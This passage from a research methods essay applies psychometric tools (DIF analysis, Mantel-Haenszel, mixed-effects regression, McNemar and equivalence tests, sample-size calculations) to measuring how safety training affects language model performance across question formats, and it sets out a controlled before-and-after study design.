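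The most widely used test for DIF comes from *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986), which applied an existing method for contingency tables to questions on a test. The analyst sorts test takers into bands by total score, compares the two groups within each band, and combines the results, without having to fit a curve.

Suppose that 100 untrained and 100 safety-trained models fall into each of two bands, with these results on one question:

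| Ability band | Untrained: right | Untrained: wrong | Safety-trained: right | Safety-trained: wrong | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 80 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 2.67 |
| Upper | 90 | 10 | 75 | 25 | 3.00 |

In the middle band, the odds of a correct answer are 80/20 = 4 for the untrained models and 60/40 = 1.5 for the safety-trained ones, so the odds ratio is 4/1.5 = 2.67. A ratio of 1 would mean no DIF. To combine the bands, write A and B for the numbers of untrained models that were right and wrong, C and D for the safety-trained models that were right and wrong, and T for the total in the band. The combined ratio is

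Σ(AD/T) / Σ(BC/T) = (16 + 11.25)/(6 + 3.75) = 2.79

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which develops large-scale exams, converts the ratio to an index by multiplying its natural logarithm by −2.35. The middle band alone gives −2.35 ln(2.67), or about −2.3, and the two bands together give about −2.4. A negative value means the question is harder for the safety-trained group.

Michaelides (2008), in *An Illustration of a Mantel-Haenszel Procedure to Flag Misbehaving Common Items*, sets out the three ETS categories, which depend on both size and statistical significance:

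- **A, negligible:** the index is smaller than 1.0 in either direction, or not significantly different from zero.
- **B, intermediate:** the index is at least 1.0 and significantly different from zero, but does not meet the conditions for C.
- **C, large:** the index is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1.0.

An index of −2.3 is well past the size threshold for category C, but 200 test takers may be too few to confirm that the question belongs there. Winsteps' *DIF*, a manual page for a test-analysis program, gives the rule of thumb that DIF is large when it exceeds 0.43 log-odds by about two standard errors. In the middle band alone, the log-odds difference is 0.98 and its standard error is 0.32. The threshold is therefore 1.08, and the question only reaches category B. With both bands, the difference is 1.03 and the standard error falls to 0.25, which lowers the threshold to 0.93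 and puts the question in category C.

### Regression with terms for format and training

Logistic regression can also test for DIF, without sorting test takers into bands. For each question, the analyst fits three models of the log-odds of a correct answer. The first contains only ability. If adding a term for group improves the fit, the question shows uniform DIF. If also adding the product of group and ability improves the fit further, the DIF is non-uniform. On one of Briggs's questions, which 28% of male and 16% of female students answered correctly, adding the group term improved the fit but adding the product did not.

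To study format, the researcher can analyse all the questions together:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = z + e + β₁T + β₂W + β₃TW

In this equation, z is the model's ability before safety training and e is the easiness of the question's content. T is 1 after safety training and 0 before, and W is 1 for a written question and 0 for multiple choice. β₁ is the change on multiple-choice questions, and β₃ is the extra change on written ones, or the format-by-training interaction in log-odds.

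In the example used earlier to define the interaction, the multiple-choice score fell from 80% to 75% and the written score from 60% to 45%. If all questions in a format are equally hard, β₁ is −0.29 and β₃ is −0.32, so the log-odds fall by 0.61 on written questions, about twice the fall on multiple choice.

This equation ignores guessing, so it can show an interaction where none exists. For instance, if the chance of knowing an answer falls from 40% to 30%, the regression would give β₃ = −0.14 even though the loss of ability is the same in both formats. In *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed benCHmarking of Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Fang and Oberski (2024) use a curve for multiple choice that levels off at the chance of a lucky guess and a curve for written answers that falls to zero. A comparison of formats before and after safety training needs the same distinction.

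### Boys, girls and the format of school tests

Research on school tests shows that question format can affect two groups differently. Reardon, Kalogrides and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between Test Item Format and Gender Achievement Gaps*, studied the 2008–09 test results of about eight million fourth- and eighth-grade pupils in 47 US states. Multiple-choice questions made up about 80% of the score on average, with a range of 39% to 100%.

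Boys did better relative to girls in states whose tests relied more on multiple choice. To account for other differences between states, the researchers adjusted for each state's gender gap on a national test that is the same everywhere. They estimated that the gap was 0.10 standard deviations more favourable to boys on a test with only multiple-choice questions than on one where written answers made up half the score. If boys and girls had identical skills, a shift of this size would make boys about 55% of the top tenth of scorers. Format explained about 25% of the variation in state gender gaps that remained after the adjustment.

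Reardon and colleagues lacked data on answers to individual questions, so they could not test for DIF. Shear tested for it with 24.5 million answers from 15-year-olds in 35 countries who took the PISA tests of mathematics and reading in 2009, 2012 or 2015. The regression was much like the one above, with gender in place of safety training.

Girls again did relatively better on written questions. Replacing an entirely multiple-choice test with an entirely written one would shift the average gender gap towards girls by 0.07 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.16 in reading. The estimated shift was towards girls in every country and every year for reading, and in 98 of 105 cases for mathematics.

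The DIF on individual questions was mostly too small for routine checks to flag. Among American pupils, written questions favoured girls by an average of 0.05 units of log-odds, and multiple-choice questions favoured boys by 0.06. Both averages are far below 0.43, the point at which DIF stops being negligible, although individual questions ranged from 0.80 in favour of boys to 0.88 in favour of girls. Small differences in the same direction add up over many questions, so checking a safety-trained model's results one question at a time could miss a consistent difference between formats.

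The gender pattern may arise because the formats test different skills that belong in the subject. Reardon and colleagues cite a study of tests in Washington state in which boys did better at identifying reasonable interpretations of a text and girls did better at producing their own. Shear tested this explanation by adjusting for each question's difficulty and the type of content and thinking it required. The difference between formats grew from 0.09 to 0.13 in mathematics and shrank from 0.11 to 0.09 in reading. But all the adjustments together explained only 12–16% of the variation in DIF, so unmeasured differences in content may still matter.

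The other explanation is that the formats also measure things the test is not supposed to, such as handwriting or willingness to guess. Two earlier studies cited by Reardon and colleagues found that differences in guessing and skipping did not explain the gaps. Skipping a question is the closest human parallel to a model's refusal, and Shear found that boys left more questions blank than girls did, especially written ones. Replacing each blank with the most common result on that question reduced but did not eliminate the format effect in reading, and left it about the same in mathematics.

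Neither explanation has been settled, partly because no one can randomly assign pupils a gender. But researchers who study safety training can copy a model, train only one of the copies, and compare the two.

### Two test takers instead of two groups

The Mantel-Haenszel example used 400 models. For questions marked right or wrong, Winsteps suggests around 1,000 test takers per group, because results from fewer than 30 depend too much on individual quirks. Testing one model before and after safety training gives only one test taker per group.

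Running each version 100 times gives a precise estimate of how often that version answers a question correctly, but the runs don't count as 100 test takers because they all have the same ability and training history. Another round of training could give a different result, as it did when two research groups trained s1.1-32B on the same refusals. Repeated runs of either trained model would not have revealed that difference.

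Comparing a single pair of models also cannot separate DIF from differences in slope. When ability falls by some amount, the log-odds of a correct answer fall by that amount times the slope a. A loss of 0.5 units lowers the log-odds by 0.30 on a question with a slope of 0.6 and by 0.75 on one with a slope of 1.5. The second question would appear to show DIF even though only the model's general ability had changed. If written questions tend to have steeper slopes than multiple-choice ones, that difference alone could produce the whole format-by-training interaction. Estimating the slopes requires results from many models of different abilities.

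One remedy is to safety-train many models and compare each with its own starting version. With 50 pairs, the researcher can estimate how much the effect varies between models and whether it is likely to recur in another model. This is expensive, and 50 pairs is far fewer than the sample sizes recommended for studies of people. The pairs are also not fully independent if many of the models descend from the same few originals, since related models may share weaknesses.

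The alternative is to use many questions instead of many models. Shear's regression estimates one average difference between formats across all questions, so it does not need a precise DIF estimate for each one. A researcher could test one model before and after safety training on several hundred questions in both formats, then fit a similar regression. The result would probably hold for similar questions, but it would apply only to that model and that round of training.

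The two remedies work well together. A regression on several hundred matched questions and a few dozen pairs could estimate the average interaction and how much it varies between models and between questions. A few dozen pairs would be too few to reliably identify individual questions with DIF, but this matters less because the format-by-training interaction is an average.

### Anchors that training may have moved

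Comparing models of equal ability requires a measure of ability that works the same way before and after training. Psychometricians use anchor items for this, which are questions they assume are equally hard for equally able members of both groups. Michaelides describes an arts test for fourth-graders in which 69 of 84 questions appeared in two successive years. Such shared questions can put the two year groups on one scale if they work the same way in both years.

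For safety training, the anchors would have to be questions that the training had not affected, but finding out which questions it affected is part of the researcher's aim. Choosing questions with unrelated content does not guarantee that they were unaffected. Training on refusals has severely lowered some models' scores on mathematics problems, even though these contain nothing to refuse.

The choice of anchors can change the conclusion. Suppose a test has equal numbers of written and multiple-choice questions, all with a slope of 1. After safety training, the log-odds of a correct answer fall by 1.0 on every written question and by 0.4 on every multiple-choice question. The same results then support several interpretations:

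| Assumption | Change in ability | DIF on multiple choice | DIF on written questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions are the anchors | −0.4 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Written questions are the anchors | −1.0 | +0.6 | 0 |
| DIF adds up to zero over the test | −0.7 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Ability has not changed | 0 | −0.4 | −1.0 |

No amount of data from this test can show which row is right. Chen, Li and colleagues state the general rule that adding any number c to the difference in ability and subtracting ac from the DIF of each question leaves the predicted answers unchanged. Shear analyzed individual questions using the third row's assumption that DIF adds up to zero.

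In every row, DIF is 0.6 lower on written questions than on multiple-choice questions. This difference is the format-by-training interaction, so a researcher can estimate the interaction without knowing which questions the training did not affect. This fails if the formats have different slopes, because changing the anchors then shifts their DIF by different amounts.

However, the size of the overall loss depends entirely on the anchors. If the log-odds had fallen by 1.0 on every question in both formats, the analysis would show a loss of ability and no DIF under any of the first three assumptions. Briggs describes the same problem in tests for people: if every question is biased against a group, no comparison within the test can distinguish the bias from lower ability. DIF can show where a loss is concentrated, but finding none does not mean that there was no loss. Checking for a loss still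 requires the ordinary scores from before and after training.

Statistical methods for finding anchors do not remove the problem. One approach, the starting point for Chen, Li and colleagues, is to prefer the interpretation in which the fewest questions have DIF. This is guaranteed to give a single answer if fewer than half of the questions have DIF. In the example, exactly half do, whether the researcher anchors on the written or the multiple-choice questions, so the rule gives no reason to prefer either. If 60% of the questions were written, a researcher following the rule would use those as the anchors and conclude that safety training had made multiple-choice questions easier. As Winsteps points out, the statistics cannot show which group is departing from its usual level, so they would not contradict this conclusion.

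Another approach is to start with all the questions as anchors, remove those that show DIF, and repeat. Michaelides warns against doing this automatically, because a question's difficulty may have changed for a good reason. If schools start teaching a topic better, questions about it will become easier for next year's pupils, and dropping them would hide real progress. Dropping every question that became harder after safety training could likewise remove most of the safety tax from the results.

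### Item response models already fitted to language models

Researchers have begun to fit item response curves to language models, mostly to make benchmarks cheaper to run or more informative. Nguyen and colleagues compared GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro-Vision with pupils from 56 populations on an eighth-grade mathematics test. Their method gave different results from ordinary accuracy because it accounted for each question's difficulty. However, placing models and pupils on one scale assumes that there is no DIF between them, meaning that the questions work the same way for both.

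Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted curves to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks. Their system uses the curves to choose each question based on the model's answers so far, so weaker models get easier questions. On MMLU, its scores predicted performance on a related benchmark better and fluctuated less during training than scores from random sampling, with one-fiftieth as many questions. Questions with wrong answer keys appeared about once in every 100 tests of 100 questions, compared with nearly every test under random sampling.

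An earlier study called item response theory a "false promise" for language models because it made scores fluctuate more. Hofmann and colleagues confirmed this for two existing methods but found that choosing questions adaptively solved the problem. But the curves still go out of date. All questions that none of the 102 models answered correctly get the same maximum difficulty, so the system cannot use those questions to tell stronger models apart.

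These curves would need checking before they could serve as anchors for measuring a safety tax. Hofmann and colleagues were interested in the first stage of training, so they left out models that had gone through later stages, which is when safety training usually takes place. Their results don't show whether the curves still hold after those stages. Adaptive testing would also give a model weakened by safety training easier questions than it gave the original version, and any DIF in those questions would distort the comparison.

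Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, come closer to the design needed here. They gave about 100 models the same questions in several languages, much as a researcher might vary the question format. The questions came from MGSM, a set of mathematics problems with written answers, and from a multilingual version of MMLU. They used the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages as anchors.

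After allowing for overall differences between languages, they found significant DIF relative to English in an average of 48.3% of the MGSM questions they tested and 31.8% of the MMLU questions. The average shift was 1.14 units of log-odds on MGSM and 1.50 on MMLU, both well above ETS's threshold of 0.64 for large DIF. Changing how a question is presented can therefore alter its difficulty for language models far more than format did for pupils in Shear's study. The two benchmarks differ in content as well as format, so these figures do not show which format is more prone to DIF.

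Choosing anchors by rank can't reveal a uniform loss, because if every question became equally harder, the rankings would stay the same and every question would look stable. Dhar and colleagues say that matching models on ability is poorly defined in their setting because language affects overall performance. Safety training may also affect it. All their models were instruction-tuned and had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

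They tested only difficulty for DIF, because slopes were too unstable to provide anchors. On a scale where 1 means all languages rank the questions identically, agreement on MGSM was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for slope. If slopes vary as much between formats as between languages, a researcher cannot assume that a multiple-choice question and its written version have the same slope. Separating a format-by-training interaction from a general loss would then require enough models to estimate the curves in each format separately.

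## A before-and-after comparison that would separate the explanations

To separate the four explanations, a study would need to test the same content in all three formats, before and after safety training. None of the studies described so far did this. The design below would do it with a single model, again using the potassium order as the example.

### Three versions of one model

The study compares a starting model with two fine-tuned copies. One copy gets safety training, and the other, the control, gets equally long fine-tuning with no safety content. If both copies lose 5 points, the cause is fine-tuning in general, not the safety content.

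The starting model should have had no safety training, or the study will measure only the effect of an additional round. Since most released chat models have had some, the researcher may first need to teach a base model to follow harmless instructions.

The control data should match the safety data in number of examples and response length, and the training settings should be identical. If the safety data pair 1,000 harmful questions with one-sentence refusals, the control data should pair 1,000 harmless questions with one-sentence answers. If the control answers were longer, a difference between the copies might only mean that the safety-trained copy had learned to reason briefly. The control data should also avoid the subjects of the test, because training on mathematics would raise the control's scores and exaggerate the safety tax.

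*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) ran a similarly controlled comparison of six fine-tuning methods, keeping the data, model and optimisation settings fixed. It studied how ordinary fine-tuning weakens safety. The methods' effects on safety hardly differed after 25,000–50,000 tokens of training, but differed sharply after 200,000–400,000. A format study should therefore include more than one length of training. The paper's results cannot isolate the effect of format, because the closed questions were about mathematics and engineering and the open-ended ones were about law and cybersecurity.

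The researcher trains each copy several times, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the examples and the initial values of any added weights. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports three such runs, with average scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe in that study. The effect of the seed also depends on the task. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), the standard deviation over five seeds was about 0.3 points on one language task and 4.3 on another.

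Safety can also vary between runs. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found surprising variance in safety scores after seemingly trivial changes to fine-tuning. The researcher should therefore check that each safety-trained copy became safer and decide, before seeing the copies' scores on ordinary tasks, what to do with any that did not.

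### Writing the same item three times

The free-response version of each item is easiest to write first, because it needs a single correct answer that a model can reach without options. In the hospital example, the prompt gives a potassium level of 3.1 and the dosing rule, and the model has to state the dose. The multiple-choice version keeps this wording and adds answer options in random order, with the wrong ones based on likely mistakes. In the agentic version, the potassium level is in the patient's record instead of the prompt, and the model has to order the dose.

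A fourth version, intermediate between the questions and the agentic task, pastes the relevant part of the patient's record into the prompt and asks the model to describe the order in words. A model that succeeds here but fails the agentic version can read the record and work out the dose, so its problem is with searching, using the tools or continuing until the task is done.

A researcher who starts from an existing multiple-choice test has to drop the questions that make no sense without their options. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) excludes questions that contain phrases such as "which of the following" or "EXCEPT", ask for the best of several descriptions, or refer to a missing figure. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) describes a screening of 4,958 medical questions in which a language model labelled each one suitable, unsuitable or borderline.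 The screening also removed questions whose options refer to one another.

In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), such screening cut MMLU-Pro from 12,032 questions to 7,130. Some of the remaining questions still had answers that a program could not check as free text.

Researchers should not use the model under study to screen the questions. Eltahir and colleagues removed reading questions that at least two of three screening models could answer without the passage. The screening itself lowered those three models' scores without the passage, so the researchers left them out when reporting that test. A similar problem would arise if researchers kept only questions that the starting model had answered correctly. Its score would be 100%, so any random change in its answers would look like a loss.

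In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) suggest a different way to save effort, by dropping questions whose outcome is unlikely to change. They ran a model ten times on MMLU-Pro and found 5,604 questions on which it was always right or always wrong. The remaining questions still included 86–89% of the changes caused by two methods of compressing the model. This works for small disturbances, but safety training can also make a model fail questions it used to get right every time. Dropping those questions would hide such losses, and could hide more in one format than in another.

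### Forced-choice and single-step scores

The researcher scores each multiple-choice item twice, first on the answer the model writes and then by forced choice. The probability of every option is worth saving along with the top letter. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends using the probability of the correct option as the score when the model answers without reasoning first, because this removes the randomness of a sampled answer. In Miller's example, it cuts the variance of the average score by two-thirds. But this score can fall when the model becomes less confident and still prefers the right option, so the researcher should report ordinary accuracy too.

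For formats that require written answers, the researcher can reduce the noise by asking each question several times. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, because this can change the average score as well as the noise.

For agentic tasks, the researcher should score each step. In the hospital task, the researcher can check the log to see whether the model searched for the right test, read the latest value, calculated the dose and submitted a valid order. But a model that fails at the first step never attempts the others, so the researcher should also test each step separately, by giving the model a correct record of the earlier steps and asking only for the next action. This measures the model's accuracy at each step without the effect of earlier errors. The researcher can then use these accuracies in the compounding formulas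 to predict the score on the whole task.

The researcher should also check what text reaches the model. Gringras tested software that split a question into parts and passed them to separate copies of a model. Of 150 inputs to the splitting step, 75 contained answer options, but at most 5 of the inputs to the first, second or third copy did. The options reappeared only in the final step, which combined the copies' answers. The copies were therefore answering open-ended versions of many multiple-choice questions.

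### Four outcomes and one scorer

Each attempt is coded as correct, wrong, refused or malformed. A failed agentic task gets the code of the first error the model did not recover from. If a model refuses at every step until it runs out of rounds, the task is coded as refused, even though the software records a timeout.

Combining these categories loses information that the study needs. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models personality and attitude questionnaires and recorded refused, inapplicable and unreadable answers under one code. That code covered 13.3% of answers overall, from 1.9% for one model to 37.8% for another. The totals don't show whether a model was unwilling to answer or had used the wrong notation.

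The same scorer should mark every format, because otherwise a difference between formats could come from the marking. This could have happened when Gringras used a program to mark multiple-choice answers and a judge model to mark open-ended ones. A judge model can mark all three formats if the researcher replaces each chosen letter with the text of the option and describes each submitted order in words. The original rule-based scores are still useful as a second measure.

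Two people then check the judge by marking a random sample of replies from each combination of version and format. The researcher removes the labels and shuffles the replies so that the markers don't know which model wrote which. The check is mainly for whether the judge's error rates changed after training, because a constant error largely cancels out. If the judge misses 10% of correct answers, a sample of 300 correct answers from each version gives the difference in miss rates a standard error of about 2.4 points. A sample of this size is large enough to detect a change of 7 points but not a change of 2.

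The sample must come from the comparison itself. In Gringras's check, a second judge agreed with the first on 90% of 200 responses, but those responses came from the main study, so the figure may not hold for the experiment on formats. *Skewed Score* (2025) offers a more formal check, a regression that estimates whether graders treat particular models or items differently. No method can blind the graders completely, because stock phrases may reveal which responses came from a safety-trained model.

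### The regression

Let P be the chance that an attempt succeeds. The main analysis is

ln(P/(1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁F + β₂S + β₃W + β₄A + β₅FW + β₆FA + β₇SW + β₈SA + u + v

F is 1 for both kinds of fine-tuned copy and 0 for the starting model. S is 1 only for safety-trained copies. W is 1 for free-response items and A is 1 for agentic ones, so multiple choice is the reference format. u is the easiness of the item, and v is the effect of the particular training run.

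The coefficients β₇ and β₈ are the format-by-training interactions left after subtracting the effect of ordinary fine-tuning. Suppose the control scores 80% on multiple choice and 60% on free response, while the safety-trained copy scores 78% and 50%. If all items are equally hard, safety content lowers the log-odds by 0.12 on multiple choice and by 0.41 on free response, so β₇ is about −0.29.

The terms u and v are random effects, so the analysis treats the items and runs as samples from larger populations. Both terms need to vary by format, because an item may be easy with options and hard without them, and one run may happen to damage tool use while another does not. If v had only one value per run, the analysis would treat thousands of answers from a single run as independent evidence of an interaction.

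Researchers already use statistical models of this kind. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares people with language models using random effects for participants and items, and removing either effect made the fit significantly worse. In *AMEL* (2026), which measured how earlier messages bias a language model's judgements, differences between items accounted for 6.6% of the variation and differences between language models for 2.6%. The researcher checked the results with a simpler regression whose standard errors allowed for correlation between related answers.

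A format study should also specify a simpler alternative analysis in advance, because a few training runs may not be enough to estimate how much runs vary. Gringras registered a mixed model and later replaced it with a logistic regression that used clustered standard errors. With eight runs of each kind, the simplest alternative is to calculate the difference between formats for each run, then compare the eight safety-trained values with the eight control values.

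The regression should let the multiple-choice curve level off at the accuracy expected from guessing. Even then, an interaction in log-odds does not prove extra damage in one format, so the researcher should also compare the percentage-point drops with those predicted from a single loss of ability.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test is a simpler check on whether two versions of a model differ in one format. It uses only the items on which the versions disagree. Write b for the number that were right before training and wrong afterwards, and c for the number that went from wrong to right. The statistic is

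χ² = (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The 1 in the formula corrects for small samples, and some versions of the test omit it.

Suppose the model answers 500 free-response items, and safety training makes it lose 48 correct answers and gain 27. The score falls by 21/500 = 4.2 points, and the statistic is (21 − 1)²/75 = 5.3, which is significant. Suppose that in multiple choice the model loses 44 and gains 31. The score falls by 2.6 points, and the statistic is 1.9, which is not significant.

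The two drops differ by 1.6 points, with a standard error of about 2.4, so these results don't show that safety training harms free response more than multiple choice. McNemar's test compares two versions within a format. It doesn't test whether the drop differs between formats, which requires a separate test of the interaction.

Gains and losses can cancel out in the average score. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared two compressed copies of one model on school mathematics problems. Their accuracy differed by 0.58 percentage points, but 9.1% of the answers were right from the first copy and wrong from the second, and 8.5% were the reverse. Across 1,707 comparisons from public records, the share of answers that changed was typically about five times the change in accuracy.

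Kübler and colleagues use an exact version of the test that detects only losses. With about 20,000 questions, it detected a drop of 0.3 points. A study of formats should test for both losses and gains, because safety training has sometimes raised scores. The test can also compare two ways of scoring one model. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses it to compare answers chosen by probability with answers given in reply to a prompt. A study of formats needs the same comparison between forced-choice scoring and written letters.

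All of this requires saving the result for every item under a fixed label. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) did not link results across conditions, so it could not use McNemar's test and had only three average scores per condition to compare.

### Why a non-significant drop is not enough

The multiple-choice drop of 2.6 points was not significant, but the model may still have lost capability. The 90% confidence interval runs from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 5.4. With only 50 items, even a fairly large loss would usually have gone undetected.

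To show that capability survived, the researcher has to rule out a loss large enough to matter. In an equivalence test, the researcher first fixes a margin m, such as 3 points, and then runs two one-sided tests. One tests the hypothesis that the score fell by m or more, and the other tests the hypothesis that it rose by m or more. If both hypotheses are rejected at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that the change is smaller than m. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −m and +m. The multiple-choice result above would fail this test with a margin of 3 points, or even 5.

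The margin should depend on how the model will be used. A hospital might accept one more failed order in 100 but not five. Researchers also have to set the margin before they see the results, as Yuan did with a margin of 5 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that each result would have passed, and warns that such figures only rule out larger effects and do not establish equivalence. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found none with a numerical margin stated in advance.

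A change can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. One way of running models as agents lowered Gringras's pooled safety scores by 0.8 points, which was significant but within the registered margin of 2 points. Falling within the margin means less when the margin is wide. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of 10 points, so it counted the two languages as equivalent despite gaps of up to 4.8 points. A company would probably not dismiss a capability loss of that size from safety training.

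Similarly, to claim that the safety tax does not depend on format, a researcher needs an equivalence test on the difference between formats, not just a nonsignificant interaction coefficient (β₇ or β₈).

### How many items

The precision of a paired comparison depends mainly on how many items change outcome. If there is little net change, the standard error of the change in score is √(q/n), where q is the share of items that change and n is the number of items. With q = 0.15 and n = 500, the standard error is about 1.7 percentage points. The difference in score change between two formats has twice the variance, so its standard error is about 2.4 points.

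To detect a difference δ between two formats with 80% power, meaning in 80% of such studies, the researcher needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2q/δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and the 0.84 to 80% power. For a difference of 3 points, n is 7.85 × 0.30/0.0009, or about 2,600. Miller uses the same kind of formula to show that detecting a 3-point gap between two models takes 969 questions. That number is much lower because Miller's comparison involves one difference instead of two and has less noise per question.

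An equivalence test needs slightly more questions. Singh gives a similar formula, with 1.64 for the 5% level and 0.84 for power. But the result must pass both one-sided tests, so 0.84 gives only about 60% power when the true change is zero. Replacing 0.84 with 1.28 gives 80% power and raises Singh's estimate for showing equivalence within 2 points on MMLU from about 2,200 questions to about 3,000.

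| Aim, with 80% power | Items if 15% change | Items if 25% change |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a 3-point change in one format | 1,300 | 2,200 |
| Detect a 3-point difference between formats | 2,600 | 4,400 |
| Show that formats differ by less than 3 points, if the true difference is zero | 2,900 | 4,800 |
| Detect a 5-point difference between formats | 940 | 1,600 |
| Show that formats differ by less than 5 points, if the true difference is zero | 1,000 | 1,700 |

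These figures rest on several assumptions, the first of which is the share of outcomes that change. Kübler and colleagues found that compression changed 15.5% or 20.6% of outcomes on MMLU-Pro, depending on the method, and the median in Singh's collection was 12%. Those models had been compressed, not safety-trained. Severe safety training must change more, since one model's score fell by 42.8 points on MATH500, which means at least 42.8% of its outcomes changed. A small pilot study should first measure the share in each format.

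The calculation also treats changes in the two formats as unrelated. If an item that becomes harder in one format tends to become harder in the other, the comparison needs fewer items. With a correlation of 0.3 between the changes, the number needed falls from 2,600 to about 1,800.

Items must also be independent, which is unlikely if many of them are versions of one template with a different patient and potassium level. Miller found that allowing for related questions could triple the standard error on a reading test. If 2,600 tasks come from 52 templates with 50 versions each, and the before-and-after changes within a template correlate at only 0.1, the tasks provide about as much information as 440 independent ones. To account for this, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calculates uncertainty by resampling whole questions together with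 all their paraphrases.

### How many training runs

The figure of 2,600 items also leaves out differences between training runs. Let τ be the standard deviation between runs in the difference between formats, and r the number of runs of each kind. The comparison between safety-trained and control copies then has a standard error of at least

√(2τ²/r)

If τ is 2 points and r is 8, this is 1 point. Even with unlimited items, the study could not reliably detect a difference of less than about 3 points between formats. With 2,600 items, the limit is between 3 and about 4 points, depending on how much averaging over runs reduces the noise in each item.

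The value of 2 points for τ is a guess. Yuan's eight runs had standard deviations of 2.3 points on one task and 1.6 on another, but these are for single tasks, not differences between formats. If a bad run damages every format equally, the damage cancels out of those differences and τ is small. If τ were as large as the 4.4 points found for average scores in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, eight runs could not reliably detect a difference of less than 6 points. By that paper's estimate, detecting a 3.2-point effect with 90% power would have taken about 40 runs of each kind, which exceeded its budget.

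An extra check that takes little compute is to run the starting model twice and analyse the second run as if it were a trained copy. Kübler and colleagues found that between 1.3% and 2.8% of outcomes changed when they reran a model or served it on different hardware or software, with no significant drop in accuracy. If the full analysis finds a format-by-training interaction between two runs of the same model, the analysis is flawed.

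### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the expected difference between safety-trained copies and controls. "Unchanged" means that the difference passes an equivalence test.

| Explanation | Forced-choice score | Free-response score | Agentic score | Most telling evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General loss of ability | Falls | Falls by the amount expected after allowing for guessing | Falls by the amount that single-step scores predict | Correct answers turn into wrong ones in every format |
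| Withheld answers | Unchanged | Falls | Falls, especially on tasks with many steps | Correct answers turn into refusals, while forced choice still picks the right option |
| Failures specific to multi-step tasks | Unchanged | Unchanged | Falls | The model states the right dose but does not complete the order |
| Scoring artefacts | Unchanged | Falls with the usual scorer but not with blind human marking | Falls only where the scorer rejects usable work | The scorer misses more correct answers after training |

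Because the comparison is paired, the researcher can see what happened to each correct answer. Suppose that, of the 48 free-response answers lost after safety training, 24 became wrong, 20 became refusals and 4 became malformed. On the same items, the control lost 30 answers, of which 26 became wrong, 2 became refusals and 2 became malformed. Both copies gained 27 correct answers. The safety-trained copy lost 18 more answers than the control, and 18 more of its losses were refusals. The wrong answers look like ordinary noise from fine-tuning, since the control had about as many, so withholding explains nearly all of the extra loss.

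Some results would fit none of the four rows. If the forced-choice score stays about the same but the model gives wrong written answers instead of refusing, it may have learned to reason too briefly, or it may recognise answers that it can no longer produce. Comparing the length of its reasoning before and after training would help distinguish these explanations. Sorting the items by whether they need calculation or only recall would also help, since shorter reasoning should mainly harm calculation.

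Several explanations may also hold at once. For example, a model could lose 3 points of ability in every format and refuse a further 5% of free-response questions. The outcome codes and the forced-choice score would estimate these two effects separately, which a single accuracy figure for each format could not do.

### A version for a small laboratory

Repeated training runs do not require a large budget. Yuan trained a 4-billion-parameter model eight times on a T4, a modest graphics processor, by adjusting only a small set of added weights. A small laboratory could use a similar set-up with 500 items, five safety-trained copies and five controls.

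Running complete agentic tasks is the most expensive part. The small study could replace them with single steps, where the model receives a correct record of the task so far and has to choose the next action. With three formats and 11 models, including the starting model, this comes to 16,500 replies. Single steps would show whether a model refuses to use tools or writes unusable actions, but not whether it gives up halfway or fails to recover from its own mistakes. A few dozen complete tasks could check for those.

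Such a study could reliably detect a difference of about 8 points between formats. That is enough to detect the larger losses reported after training on stock refusals, but not the 1- or 2-point differences reported for gentler methods. The study also could not show that formats are equivalent within a useful margin. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, calculates clustered standard errors, corrections for multiple comparisons and sample sizes. Its sample-size formula is for a gap between two models, so the researcher has to double the variance when comparing two formats.

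If money runs short, the researcher should drop the third format before cutting the control or the repeated runs, because a clear comparison of two formats is more useful than an ambiguous one of three.

### Cost, contamination and imperfect matching

The full study would be expensive. Eight runs of each kind plus the starting model make 17 models to test. Giving each one 2,600 items in three formats takes about 133,000 attempts, a third of which are agentic tasks with up to eight rounds each. Writing the items may cost even more, since two physicians wrote only 300 tasks for MedAgentBench. Developers of commercial models can afford this more easily than outsiders, and they already have versions of their models from before safety training.

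A second difficulty is contamination, since a model may have seen the test questions and answers during pretraining. Comparing versions of the model may not cancel this effect, even though all of them had the same exposure. If the model has memorised which option is correct in a published multiple-choice test, that memory could survive training that damages its ability to work out the answer. Multiple-choice scores would then stay steady while free-response scores fell. New questions, or old ones with new numbers, reduce this risk.

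The fine-tuning data can overlap with the test too. Yuan found no test prompt word for word in the training data, but at least 131 of the 160 tool-call questions concerned a company that also appeared in the preference pairs. The researcher should therefore look for shared names, documents and templates as well as exact matches, and make sure that the safety and control data overlap with the test to the same extent.

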